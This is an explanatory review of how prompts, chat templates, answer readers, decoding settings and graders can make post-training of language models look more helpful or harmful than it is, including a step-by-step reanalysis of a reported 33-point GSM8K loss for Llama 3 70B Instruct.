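Fine-tuning can greatly change how a model writes while leaving its accuracy almost unchanged. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, Han (2026) trained Qwen3.8-27B to write short, plain Korean instead of long, formatted answers. The median response length fell from at least 1,329 characters to 152 or fewer in each of three training runs.

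Han then tested the model on KoBBQ, a set of questions about Korean social stereotypes. Some questions provide enough information to answer, and the correct response to the others is that the answer is unknown. On the answerable questions, accuracy was 88.2% before training and 89.8% after the style training. It stayed between 86.2% and 89.8% through later rounds of training, including a DPO safety stage.

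The rate at which the model answered questions it should have left open rose by an average of 0.8 points across three runs after training on the short answers (range 0.5 to 1.3). In three control runs with the same prompts but the original long answers, the rate fell by an average of 1.5 points. The form of the training answers therefore affected a behaviour that Han had not targeted.

The results of a second test looked more like a lost ability, but most of the loss could come from the style-trained model writing less. When asked about investments, the original model included 27.6% of the required risk warnings and the style-trained model only 6.1%. The difference disappeared when Han told both models to answer in 200 characters or fewer, and it was only three to five percentage points with limits of 400 or 800 characters. Han could not confirm which checkpoint had produced the answers in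 the investment tests, so this result is less reliable than the KoBBQ scores. The study also has no mathematics test, and its answerable questions require far less reasoning than AIME.

### What reasoning training does to instruction following

Training a model to reason can also weaken its ability to follow instructions. *Trade-offs in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhao, Sui and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models with the instruct models they came from. On IFEval, which tests checkable instructions, Qwen2.5 32B Instruct scored 77.3%, while s1.1-32B, the reasoning model derived from it, scored 37.3%. The drop was smaller for DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter distilled Llama model, from 89.8% to 76.9%. In one failure, that model interpreted the request correctly and planned a suitable answer, but added the word "the" to a closing sentence that the user had specified exactly.

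Part of the loss could be reversed without training. When Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o summarise the reasoning of s1.1-32B and let the model answer from the summary, its IFEval score rose to 54.2%, recovering about two-fifths of the loss. Its MMLU-Pro score rose from 43.8% to 69.6%, slightly above the instruct model's 67.1%. GPT-4o may have corrected some of the reasoning as it summarised. But s1.1-32B also improved on both tests when it skipped its reasoning, scoring 42.3% on IFEval and 48.4% on MMLU-Pro, so at least some of its failures came from the long reasoning.

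## How prompts, chat templates and answer readers change the score

In an example from *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026), a question asks for a runner's average speed, and the right answer is option B, 5 metres per second. The base model Qwen2.5 7B ends its reply with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." A version of it trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics ends with `\boxed{B}`, the LaTeX command that draws a box around a final answer. Both replies are right, but an answer reader that accepts only boxed answers marks the base model wrong. Lyu tested both models on 500 multiple-choice science questions from ARC-Challenge. Reinforcement learning appeared to raise accuracy by 30.6 points when the replies were scored with a box-only reader, but by 9.8 points when the same replies were scored with a reader that also accepted answers stated in the text.

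To turn a question into a score, a tester has to choose the wording, any worked examples, the chat template, the answer format to ask for, the answer reader, and a rule for deciding whether an answer matches the key. A mistake in any of these can lower one model's score more than the other's. If the base model loses more points, post-training looks better than it was and real damage may go unnoticed. If the post-trained model loses more, the tester may report damage that never happened.

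### Extra instructions

Adding instructions that should make no difference can lower a model's score. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, tested models on mathematics, code and multi-hop question answering, which requires combining several facts, and kept the tasks each model solved. For each task, they wrote five instructions describing the length, keywords, style, method and structure of the model's successful answer, then gave it the task again with those instructions added. The first answer had already met all five, so the model was clearly able to follow them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 91.4% of its tasks again, and many models with 32 to 72 billion parameters solved between 65% and 82%.

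The instructions cause only part of this loss. When the researchers only reworded the mathematics problems to make them equally long, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct failed 7.3% of the tasks it had solved before, compared with 13.5% when they added the instructions. In five of the six models tested this way, rewording alone produced about half of the loss or more, though the paper calls its effect negligible. A test that includes only solved tasks will include some that the model barely solved, and almost any change to the prompt will make it fail some of those.

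In a preliminary comparison of post-training types on mathematics, Qi and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5 models trained by reinforcement learning held up best under the added instructions, and those fine-tuned on long chains of thought held up worst. Their main results show a less consistent pattern. The table gives the percentage of previously solved tasks that each model solved again with the added instructions, first for the ordinary instruct model and then for the model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's reasoning.

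| Family and size | Mathematics | Multi-hop questions | Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, 7B | 86.5 / 80.5 | 58.4 / 58.3 | 51.2 / 86.4 |
| Llama, 8B | 87.2 / 75.2 | 69.8 / 58.4 | 55.6 / 77.2 |
| Qwen, 14B | 90.3 / 88.8 | 70.6 / 67.0 | 42.8 / 81.7 |
| Qwen, 32B | 92.8 / 92.2 | 76.4 / 62.4 | 55.9 / 92.1 |

On mathematics, the reasoning models' disadvantage almost vanishes at the larger sizes, and on code they are far more robust than the instruct models. The paper also treats the Qwen instruct models as examples of supervised fine-tuning, but *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out that they have typically been through reinforcement learning too. The evidence does not support a general ranking of training methods.

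The study included no base models. But in most comparisons, the post-trained model gets written instructions and the base model gets worked examples, so a loss of this kind would make post-training look more harmful than it was.

### Worked examples and chat templates

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested two mathematics base models with four prompts. One was the question alone, another put four worked examples before the question, and a third used Qwen's chat template. The last was DeepSeek's R1-Zero template, which presents a conversation between a user and an assistant and tells the assistant to put its reasoning and answer in separate tags. The table shows average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks, including AIME 2024 and MATH-500.

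| Prompt | Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math 7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question alone | 33.1% | 38.2% |
| Qwen template | 24.2% | 26.5% |
| Four worked examples | 19.7% | 23.8% |
| R1 template | 7.9% | 0.0% |

Suppose training brought the smaller model to 40%. The gain would be 32 points if the tester had measured the base model with the R1 template, 16 points with the Qwen template and 7 points with the question alone. The choice of baseline prompt would matter more than most of the training differences researchers argue about.

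Worked examples are the standard way to help a base model, but they made these Qwen models do worse. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen pretrained them on questions joined directly to their answers, which would make a bare question the most familiar prompt. The Llama and DeepSeek models, by contrast, attempted an answer more often with the R1 template than with no template, and DeepSeek-V3-Base attempted an answer least often when it got only the question. Giving every base model the same prompt therefore isn't enough to make a comparison fair.

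The effect persists in a larger model. Hu and colleagues found that the Qwen2.5 32B base model scored 70.1% on MATH-500 when given only the question, and 46.8% and 41.7% with two chat templates. SimpleRL-32B, which another group trained from that base model by reinforcement learning, scored 89.2% with the first template. Its lead is 42 points if the base model also gets that template, but 19 points if the base model gets only the question. When the researchers kept the base model on the question alone and lowered the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.6 for both models, the base model scored 75.2% and SimpleRL-32B scored 82.4%, a lead of 7 points. Adjusting scores by a fixed amount would not correct for the template, because the same templates hardly changed the base model's score on GPQA.

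Chat templates can also lower the scores of the post-trained models they are made for. On MMLU, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that the template raised accuracy by about a point, though it also made models more overconfident. In a check on mathematics with six post-trained models, however, *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues, 2026) found that adding the template to a prompt with one worked example lowered accuracy. This may be because replies were limited to 50 tokens. A template encourages the model to explain itself, so it may run out of room before giving an answer. But Qwen3-32B did best with a prompt that included the template, scoring 51.4% compared with 34.8% for the plain one-example prompt, though the wording of the two prompts also differed.

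A template can even change which ability the tester measures. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned released reasoning models from Alibaba, OpenAI and NVIDIA to reason in Greek. In one test, a default setting in their software made the chat template switch off the model's reasoning. As a result, the share of replies without the requested final line appeared to fall from 24% to 1.1%, although the model had not improved. Nothing in the output files showed that reasoning was off, and they caught the mistake only because they had regenerated a result they already knew.

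### Baselines that were too low

Some published comparisons have understated the base model's accuracy. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven reinforcement learning papers in their 2025 essay *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*. According to Lyu, they found that most of the papers reported lower accuracy for their base models than the official figures, and they named answer format and parsing among the causes.

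Something similar may have happened with SimpleRL-Zoo, a set of models trained from various base models by reinforcement learning on mathematics. The SimpleRL-Zoo paper reported that training raised Qwen2.5-Math 7B from 38.0% to 56.6% on MMLU. When Lyu ran the same two models and accepted answers in the text as well as in a box, the base model scored 53.6% and the trained model 57.4%. The two sets of results differ by about 16 points for the base model but by less than one point for the trained model. The tests also used different questions, prompts and sampling settings, so the answer reader may not explain the whole difference.

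Trying many prompts on the base model and reporting the best score would instead bias the comparison in that model's favor, because the highest of several noisy scores is usually too high. A fairer method would be to choose each model's prompt using a separate set of questions, and to try the same number of prompts on both models.

### The requested answer format

Mathematics prompts often require the answer in a box so that a program can find it. One such prompt used the format `\boxed{ANSWER}`, with "ANSWER" as a placeholder. Westerhoff and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B copied the placeholder itself in 43.8% of its replies. With the same prompt, Qwen2.5 3B Instruct left out the box in 99.5% of its replies, typically because it ran out of tokens first, and scored 0.1%. With one worked example to show the format, it scored 22.6%. Both models are post-trained, so a comparison that used this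 prompt for them and worked examples for a base model would have made post-training look very damaging.

The same fault can make a new method appear to improve reasoning. Westerhoff and colleagues tested a system that skips or repeats some of a model's layers for each question. With the placeholder prompt, the system raised accuracy on some models, but only by repairing the format of their answers. With a prompt that already produced readable answers, its first choice was always to run the layers in the usual order, so the gain disappeared.

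Asking for a shorter answer can reverse a result. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that all 12 of their fine-tuned models did worse than the starting model on commonsense questions, with a deficit of 3.0 points. When they asked 300 of the questions again and requested only a letter, the deficit became a lead of 1.7 points, which is five questions and could easily be chance. They conclude that the models had never lost the ability. The test suggests that the models could still choose the right answers, but it doesn't rule out damage to long reasoning, because the original deficit appeared only when the models reasoned at length. A letter-only prompt also doesn't suit every task. On logic questions with three options, it lowered the starting model's score to 29.6%, below the 33% expected from guessing.

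### How the answer reader chooses an answer

A reply often mentions several options, and the answer reader has to pick one. Kirouane and Petrocheilos asked models to finish with a line that stated their answer, but their program instead recorded the last option mentioned anywhere in the reply. If a model answered B and then explained why C and D were wrong, the program recorded D. On one set of questions, this gave the fine-tuned model a 29.8-point advantage that disappeared when the program read the requested line first.

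The fault penalised wordy models, and in that study the fine-tuned model was the terser one. When a base model is compared with an assistant, the assistant may well be wordier because it explains why the other options are wrong, so the same fault could make post-training appear to cause severe damage. It would also penalise a base model that answered correctly and then wrote another question.

Lyu designed *Same Answer, New Box* to measure how much of a gain comes from the answer reader. The study covers seven pairs of models, each with a base model and a model trained from it by reinforcement learning, with no supervised fine-tuning in between. Every model answered up to 500 questions from each of eight benchmarks under two prompts. One prompt asked for the answer in a box, and the other did not ask for any format, although some models' default chat templates did. Lyu saved the replies and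 graded them several times, changing only the reader.

Some of the readers were copies of public evaluation and training code. The other was Lyu's own, which accepts a letter in a box, after "the answer is" or "Answer:", on a line by itself, or after "option" or "choice". If it finds none of these, it counts the question as wrong. The gain that a public reader reports is $g_{\text{reported}}$, the gain under Lyu's fixed reader is $g_{\text{fixed}}$, and the part that comes from answer format is

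$$\text{format share} = \frac{g_{\text{reported}} - g_{\text{fixed}}}{g_{\text{reported}}}$$

For the 500 science questions, this is (30.6 − 9.8)/30.6, or 68%.

The main estimate uses MMLU, MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge, which are outside the mathematics the models trained on, so a gain there would suggest that learning mathematics had improved reasoning more generally. Lyu pooled 46 comparisons from four of the pairs, keeping those where a public reader showed a clear gain and the fixed reader could find enough answers from both models. The average reported gain was 22.5 points, but it was 4.0 points under the fixed reader, so 82% of the reported gain came from answer format (95% interval 77% to 87%).

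The cause was that the trained models boxed their answers more often than the base models did. Among replies in which the fixed reader found an answer, 26.6% of those from the base models and 58.3% of those from the trained models contained a box. The gap was wider (34.7% and 81.9%) on questions where neither model reached the token limit, so cut-off replies do not explain it. On MATH-500 and GSM8K, both kinds of model boxed almost all their answers, and the gain was nearly the same with box-only readers as with the fixed reader. The models' large gains in mathematics are therefore not an artefact of boxing.

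### How far the 82% can be trusted

Lyu wrote the fixed reader, so the estimate could reflect its quirks. No human has checked the replies, but two language models read 2,720 of them without knowing which model had written them or what the right answers were, and a third settled their disagreements. Their readings put the format share at 77%. When the fixed reader found an answer, their readings matched it 98.6% of the time.

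The choice of public reader matters much more. The table shows the gain that each one reported on the replies from the opening example.

| Reader | Where it looks | Reported gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH and Open-Reasoner-Zero code | The box only | +30.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math code | The box, then letters in the text | +1.0 |
| simple-evals code | A line that begins "Answer:" | −1.8 |
| Fixed reader | The box or a stated answer in the text | +9.8 |

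Even the fixed reader overstated the gain here. It found no answer in 56 of the base model's 500 replies, many of which gave the right option in a form it did not recognise. On a sample of 80 questions, the language models judged both models 90% accurate.

On MMLU, the choice of answer reader could turn a gain into a loss. Between Qwen2.5-Math 7B and its SimpleRL-Zoo successor, with the prompt that asked for a boxed answer, the score rose 31.8 points under the box-only MATH reader and 3.8 under the fixed reader, but fell 12.2 under the Qwen2.5-Math reader. That last reader uses a different rule on MMLU, which looks for single letters in the text and ignores capitalization, so it can mistake the word "a" for option A. The simple-evals reader gave the trained model a score of exactly zero in 14 of 25 comparisons, because it looks for a line that neither prompt requested.

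Most of the 82% depends on readers that check only the box. They account for 89% of the reported gain in the pooled comparisons, and they use essentially the same rule. For the Qwen2.5-Math reader alone, the format share was 56%. Lyu also applied the box-first readers to benchmarks for which the readers' own code does not use them, and says the 82% is not an estimate for published gains. Still, at least 13 of the 17 published results of this kind that Lyu examined came from programs that extract answers from generated text, so the same fault could affect them.

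The result also depends on the models and prompts. Three Qwen pairs account for 98.5% of the pooled gain, and all four pairs have about seven billion parameters. In an earlier pilot with a different prompt, one of these pairs had a format share of 31% on MMLU, compared with 88% and 86% under the two main prompts. The one larger pair with enough data was Qwen2.5 32B and DAPO, which was trained from it by reinforcement learning. Its format share was 2.1%. The base model boxed 99.2% of its answers when asked to, and DAPO boxed 14.8% without being asked, so little of the usual difference in format was left. This pair also differs from the others in training recipe, so its size may not explain the low share.

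### Matching the answer to the key

Once a program has found an answer, it must decide whether the answer is equivalent to the one in the key, and this can fail even on multiple-choice questions. When the Open-Reasoner-Zero reader finds no boxed answer, it returns the whole reply, and Lyu's scoring compared only the first character with the key. A reply that began with "Answer" therefore counted as option A. The base models received credit for about 7% of their replies through such accidental matches, compared with about 5% for the trained models, slightly favoring the base models.

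Number formats can also cause scoring errors. In Greek, 17.500 means seventeen thousand five hundred and 3,5 means three and a half, but the program that Kirouane and Petrocheilos used assumed English punctuation. It marked five correct answers wrong because it treated the point as a decimal point. It could also turn 3,5 into 35 and so accept a wrong answer. The five errors changed one mathematics score by less than half a point. Such errors lower the score of whichever model writes numbers in the local style, which is likely to be the fine-tuned one.

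### A 19-point loss among unreadable answers

Reinforcement learning does not always make answers easier to find. In a small pilot, Lyu tested Llama 3.1 8B and the SimpleRL-Zoo model trained from it on 50 questions from ARC-Challenge and 50 from MMLU. With the fixed reader, the trained model scored 19 points below its base, with a 95% interval from 8 to 31 points. Taken at face value, that gap would be strong evidence of damage.

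But the reader found an answer in 80 of the base model's replies and in only 53 of the trained model's. Of those answers, the base model got 59 right (73.8%) and the trained model 40 (75.5%). The entire deficit of 19 questions comes from replies in which the reader found no answer. Results also varied among the other programs here. The score didn't change with the MATH reader, fell 16 points with the Qwen2.5-Math reader and rose 5 points with the Open-Reasoner-Zero reader.

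Lyu concludes that the pilot shows a collapse in readability and not a loss of capability. The collapse is clear, but the data can't show that capability was unchanged, because the two percentages refer to different sets of questions. If the trained model gave a clear answer mainly when a question was easy, its 75.5% would overstate its capability. ARC-Challenge also makes up 64% of the trained model's readable answers and 56% of the base model's, which would raise the trained model's percentage relative to the base model's if those questions are easier than the MMLU ones.

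The main study gives a reason to expect such a bias. When the fixed reader found an answer in a base model's reply, that answer was right about 64% of the time. When it found none, language models reread the reply and found a correct answer only 39% of the time. For the trained models, the figures were about 63% and 52%. Replies that the fixed reader couldn't read were less often correct in both groups, but the gap was larger for base models.

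In the Llama pilot, 20 of the base model's replies and 47 of the trained model's were unreadable. If none of the trained model's unreadable replies were right and all of the base model's were, the trained model would be 39 points behind. In the opposite case, it would be 28 points ahead. Even if the readable answers were a fair sample, the 1.7-point difference would have a margin of error of about 15 points. With only 100 questions, the easiest remedy is to read the 67 unreadable replies by hand. A tester could also compare the models only on questions for which both gave a readable answer, or send each model a short follow-up prompt for the letter of its answer.

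### Format failures that are real

One might object that correcting scores for format excuses a real fault, because a model should give its answer in the form requested. A correct solution in the wrong place is useless if software has to read it, and a user who asked for one letter has reason to complain about a page of text.

DAPO shows that such faults can be genuine. Hu and colleagues adapted their answer reader to the format that DAPO's prompt requests, yet the model scored 68.0% on MATH-500, slightly below its base model's 70.1%. On AIME 2024, it scored 50.6%, compared with the base model's 16.8%. The likely cause is DAPO's training data, in which every answer was a whole number. AIME answers are also whole numbers, but many MATH-500 answers are not. On a multiple-choice question about a planet's rotation, the model reasoned correctly to option C, wrote "Answer: C", then ended with "Answer: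 3". A more lenient answer reader could recover the C, but the model's final answer was still wrong, probably because of its reinforcement learning.

A missing answer is also a real failure. In Lyu's earlier pilot with Qwen2.5-Math 7B, the fixed reader found no answer in 45% of the base model's replies and 24% of the trained model's. The trained model scored 12.4 points higher overall, but only about one point higher among replies with a readable answer. Much of its gain came from stating an answer more often, which is useful to users even if the model has not become better at science.

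Whether a format failure is the model's fault depends partly on whether the prompt asked for the format. It is unreasonable to mark a model wrong for omitting a box that nobody requested. If the prompt does request one, omitting it is a failure to follow instructions, though base models have had little training in following them. In Lyu's study, changes in format accounted for 86% of the reported gain when the prompt requested no format, and still 79% when it asked for a box.

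A tester can report accuracy both over all replies and over only those that followed the format, without deciding which view is right. Kirouane and Petrocheilos did this for their Greek version of Alibaba's Qwen3.6. The table shows the model's percentage scores before and after fine-tuning.

| Subject | All replies | Replies with the requested final line | Replies without that line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
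| Mathematics | 92.9 → 83.3 | 96.0 → 95.8 | 3.3 → 18.2 |
| Commonsense | 82.4 → 75.8 | 82.8 → 78.8 | 0.5 → 22.9 |
| Logic | 42.6 → 37.3 | 42.7 → 39.5 | 0.2 → 46.3 |

In mathematics, the loss of almost ten points nearly disappears among replies that followed the format. In commonsense and logic, about three-fifths of the losses remain. The warning about the Llama pilot also applies here, especially in logic, where nearly half of the fine-tuned model's replies lacked the final line. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers later cut the overall share of replies without that line from 24% to 2.5%, while a control run with random rewards did not reduce it.

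## A reported 33-point loss on GSM8K, examined step by step

*Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) reports that the base version of Llama 3 70B solved 90.82% of the GSM8K test questions, while the instruct version solved only 58.15%. The test has 1,319 questions, so chance cannot explain a gap that large. However, the two models sampled their answers differently and wrote them in different formats, and a different program read each model's answers. Most of the gap also disappears when the prompt includes worked examples.

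### What the study reports

The study covers eight base models and their instruct versions, ranging from 0.6 billion to a trillion parameters. Each model attempted every question 20 times, and the score is pass@20, which counts a question as solved if any attempt is right. The table gives the GSM8K results as percentages.

| Model | No examples: base / instruct | Eight examples: base / instruct |
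| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 86.50 / 84.84 | 83.25 / 85.82 |
| SmolLM 3B | 86.50 / 72.02 | 93.25 / 90.07 |
| Llama 3 3B | 56.71 / 61.86 | 73.92 / 81.27 |
| Qwen3 8B | 97.65 / 67.93 | 92.95 / 96.06 |
| Qwen3 14B | 97.72 / 67.02 | 96.21 / 97.42 |
| Llama 3 70B | 90.82 / 58.15 | 95.37 / 91.51 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 96.59 / 69.90 | 97.12 / 95.83 |
| Kimi-K2 | 98.86 / 67.63 | 97.88 / 95.83 |

Munjal and colleagues conclude that instruct models rely on worked examples, while base models reason well without them. They found a similar pattern on MedCalc, a set of clinical calculations. Without examples, the base model outscored the instruct model in six of the eight pairs, including by 6.78 points for Llama 3 70B and 6.11 points for Kimi-K2.

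The paper does not claim that instruction tuning always does harm. On MATH-500, Llama 3 3B rose from 29.0% for the base model to 67.2% for the instruct version, and SmolLM 3B rose from 72.0% to 86.2%. The paper concludes that small models gain a lot and large ones little. Its stated aim was to see whether a base model with a stronger sampling method can match an instruct model. The answer is useful to anyone choosing between the two, but it doesn't show what instruction tuning did to the model's ability.

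### Twenty attempts that were nearly copies

The base models used CoT-decoding, a method from *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting* (Wang and Zhou, 2024). It starts one reply with each of the most likely first tokens, here the top 20, and then always picks the most likely next token. In one of the paper's examples, a shopper buys 16 glasses and every second one is discounted. The most likely reply from Google's PaLM 2 was "$60.00", which is wrong. When the reply started with "We", the tenth most likely first token, the model worked through the arithmetic and reached the right answer, $64.

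The instruct models instead generated 20 ordinary samples per question at a temperature of 0.05. Sampling at temperature $T$ raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$, which is 20 here, and rescales the results to sum to one. If two possible next tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40%, the odds in favor of the first rise from 1.5:1 to $1.5^{20}$:1, or about 3,300:1. A less likely token has a real chance of being sampled only when it is nearly tied with the most likely one, so most of the 20 replies to a question will be almost the same.

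Suppose that a model answers 100 questions. In a single attempt, it has a 95% chance on 60 of them, a 30% chance on another 30 and a 2% chance on the last 10. Its pass@20 depends on how many of the 20 attempts are really different from one another:

| Independent attempts among the 20 | Expected pass@20 |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 66% |
| 2 | 76% |
| 5 | 86% |
| 20 | 93% |

Two models with the same ability could therefore differ by 27 points if one made 20 varied attempts and the other repeated a single attempt 20 times.

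Wang and Zhou tested their method on both versions of Mistral 7B, with ten replies per question. They kept only the reply whose answer the model was most confident in, so these scores are for one answer per question, not the best of ten. MultiArith is a set of arithmetic word problems, and the year-parity questions ask whether a celebrity was born in an even or an odd year.

| Test | Base: most likely reply → CoT-decoding | Instruct: most likely reply → CoT-decoding |
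| --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 9.9 → 25.1 | 31.2 → 38.2 |
| MultiArith | 14.3 → 45.7 | 37.8 → 66.5 |
| Year parity | 35.0 → 66.0 | 62.2 → 73.5 |

When both models use the same decoding method, the instruct model scores higher on every test. If only the base model gets CoT-decoding, the order reverses on two tests, with the base model ahead by 7.9 points on MultiArith and 3.8 on year parity, and its deficit on GSM8K shrinks from 21.3 points to 6.1.

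Llama 3's instruct models also do very well on GSM8K when their attempts vary. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky et al., 2024) sampled 10,000 answers to each of 128 test problems. The 70-billion-parameter instruct model solved all but one, and that one had a wrong answer key. Ten thousand attempts is far more than 20, but the paper also gives success rates for the eight-billion-parameter instruct model, which was right at least 75% of the time on 84 problems, 25–75% on 29, 10–25% on 10 and less than 10% on 5. Even if every problem had the lowest success rate in its range, 20 independent attempts would solve about 95% of them. It is hard to believe that a model almost nine times as large solves only 58%.

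### Reasoning inside JSON

The instruct models had to reply in JSON, a structured data format, with their reasoning in one field and a "short and direct" answer in another. The prompt also included the instruction to "generate the required score", which suits a clinical calculation better than a word problem. A program repaired malformed JSON.

The base models could write freely. A small second model, Qwen3 0.6B, then extracted the first final answer from each reply without seeing the question. This meant that a base model could still be marked correct if it answered correctly and then went on to write a new question. The instruct models' replies did not go through this extraction step.

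Writing in JSON can make reasoning worse. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) found that asking for JSON lowered MATH-500 scores by 9.1 points for Qwen3 8B and 11.9 for SmolLM3 3B, even when no software forced the output to be valid. Most of the loss disappeared when the model answered freely and then reformatted its answer in a separate step. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), heavy JSON instructions lowered GPT-4o-mini's score on hard competition problems by 26 points.

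GSM8K is easier, and JSON output seems to lower scores less there. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that merely requesting JSON had a small or even beneficial effect on 200 GSM8K questions. Forcing every token to fit a JSON grammar lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by 25.3 points but Qwen3 8B's by only 1.2. Munjal and colleagues describe a JSON request and a repair step rather than a forced grammar. Their Qwen3 8B scored 28 points lower without examples than with them, and the JSON request alone probably doesn't explain that gap.

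### Eight examples and a second grader

With eight worked examples in the prompt, Llama 3 70B's instruct model trails its base model by 3.86 points, down from 32.67. The examples raise the instruct model's score by 33.36 points and the base model's by 4.55. The weights are the same with and without examples, so the instruct model can do most of this arithmetic. The instruct model leads in four of the eight model pairs, even though it had little more than one real attempt and the base model had 20.

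Munjal and colleagues take this as a sign that instruct models need examples to reason. But worked examples also show a model what an acceptable answer looks like, so the improvement could come from better reasoning, better formatting or both.

The scores without examples seem a poor measure of ability. The smallest Qwen instruct model beats Kimi-K2 by 17 points, although Kimi-K2 has more than a thousand times as many parameters, and Llama 3 70B scores below Llama 3 3B. Apart from the smallest Qwen, every instruct model from three billion parameters to a trillion scores between 58% and 72%. A shared fault in the prompt or the scoring would produce this pattern more readily than seven separate losses of ability.

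The study graded MATH-500 answers with two programs, a standard grader and Math-Verify. Qwen3 14B's instruct version trailed its base model by 10.8 points under the standard grader and by 0.8 under Math-Verify. Qwen3 8B's instruct version trailed by 12.4 points under the standard grader and tied under Math-Verify. Kimi-K2's instruct version led by 0.4 points, or two questions, under the standard grader and trailed by the same amount under Math-Verify. Neither grader is reliable. Math-Verify rejected a correct answer of one quarter because the model had used a different LaTeX command for the fraction, and both rejected "C" when the key had "(C)". Llama 3 3B's instruct version beat its base model under both graders, by 38.2 and 30.6 points, and this gain is more convincing because the decoding favoured the base model.

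The study also found that instruct models did much worse on Math-Perturb Hard, which alters MATH problems so that a familiar solution no longer works. Kimi-K2 fell from 94.20% to 76.34%. The table covers only instruct models, so it can't show that base models would have held up better. Scores again depended on the grader. Qwen3 14B scored 39.78% on the altered problems with one grader and 68.10% with the other.

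### The developer's own scores

Meta's model card for Llama 3 70B Instruct gives a GSM8K score of 93.0% with eight worked examples. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 95.1% for the later 3.1 version, also with eight. Munjal and colleagues call their model "Llama3-70B" and do not specify the release. Their eight-example score, 91.51%, is slightly below both figures even though the model had 20 attempts. This would be expected if the 19 extra attempts added almost nothing.

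These figures are not directly comparable to the 58.15%, because the prompt for that score had no examples. MGSM, a set of GSM8K problems translated into other languages, offers a closer comparison. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that the 3.1 version scores 86.9% on it without examples. A model that solves 87% of such problems in translation should solve more than 58% in English. *An Empirical Study of LLM Reasoning Ability Under Strict Output Length Constraint* (2025) reports GSM8K scores of 94.9% for Llama 3.1 70B and 76.2% for Llama 3.2 3B. The larger model leads by 19 points there but trails by 4 in the disputed comparison.

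### Repeated rows in the MedCalc results

The MedCalc tables seem to contain reporting errors. Without examples in the prompt, the base versions of SmolLM 3B and Llama 3 3B have identical scores, to two decimal places, in six of the seven categories. The percentages fit a test of 1,047 questions, on which the two models would differ by only two answers. Two unrelated models are unlikely to agree so closely, so one row may be a faulty copy of the other. These rows also produce the two largest MedCalc gaps, 22.63 and 33.14 points in favour of the base models, when the prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning but gives no examples. With one worked example, the gaps shrink to 1.05 and 11.85 points.

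Another row of scores appears twice, once for the base version of Qwen3 0.6B with one example and once for Qwen3 8B without examples. All eight base models also have identical scores with and without an instruction to think step by step, which suggests that each ran only once. Munjal and colleagues use this comparison to argue that instruct models depend more on the prompt than base models do, but a single run can't show how much a base model depends on it.

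Guessing may explain part of the base models' lead on MedCalc. The answer to many questions about risk, severity and diagnosis is a clinical score, usually a small whole number. With ten equally likely scores, 20 independent blind guesses include the right one 88% of the time. Without examples, the base models led in all eight pairs on risk and diagnosis and in seven on severity. On laboratory calculations, where lucky guesses are rarer, the instruct model led in three pairs. The 0.6-billion-parameter base model scored 93.33% on diagnosis, compared with 68.33% for Kimi-K2's instruct version, and better clinical reasoning is unlikely to explain the gap.

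### What remains unexplained

Munjal and colleagues acknowledge many of these problems. They write that their results depend on the grader, the prompt and the decoding settings, that they checked only a limited number of answers by hand, and that they make no causal claims about instruction tuning. They leave testing instruct models with identical sampling methods to future work. They also write that they kept settings consistent within comparisons, but they didn't do so when comparing base and instruct models.

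The difference in decoding settings explains why the instruct model rarely recovered from a failed first attempt, while the base model got 20 distinct attempts, but not why the instruct model's first attempt failed so often. A single attempt by this model should solve roughly 90% of GSM8K questions, yet here 20 nearly identical attempts solved 58%. The low temperature and the JSON format don't explain the failures by themselves either, if both stayed in place when the examples raised the score to 91.51%.

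The model may have written "18 dollars" in the answer field when the grader accepted only "18". Near-identical replies would repeat the same mistake 20 times, whereas 20 varied replies would probably include a bare number. Eight examples would show the model the right form. This explanation fits the large recoveries, but it is a guess, because the study doesn't describe how it compared GSM8K answers with the key. It also doesn't explain why the smallest Qwen model avoided the loss.

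### A rerun that would settle it

The easiest check, which needs no new runs, is to read a random 100 of the 552 Llama 3 70B Instruct replies that were marked wrong and count how many contain the right answer. If most do, the loss is largely a scoring error.

If most are really wrong, the next step is to rerun the instruct model on the same questions without examples, changing one condition at a time:

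| Change from the original run | What a score near 90% would mean |
| --- | --- |
| Free text instead of JSON, with the temperature still at 0.05 | The JSON prompt caused most of the loss |
| CoT-decoding with 20 first tokens, still in JSON | The model could solve the questions, but near-identical attempts hid this |
| Both changes, with the second model extracting the answers | The causes acted together |

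The base model should also be run at a temperature of 0.05, since its 90.82% may depend heavily on having 20 different attempts. The report should give pass@1 as well as pass@20 for both models, and name the exact release. If the instruct model still scored near 58% when answering in free text, with varied attempts and the same answer extraction as the base model, the evidence for a real loss on questions without examples would be much stronger.

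## Contaminated benchmarks and familiarity with the task

A comparison can be misleading if one of the models was trained on the test questions, even when the prompts, decoding settings and answer parsers are identical. GSM8K and MATH have been public since 2021, so pretraining data gathered from the web may well include their questions and answers. Post-training data may include them too, or may include enough similar questions for the model to learn what kind of answers the test requires.

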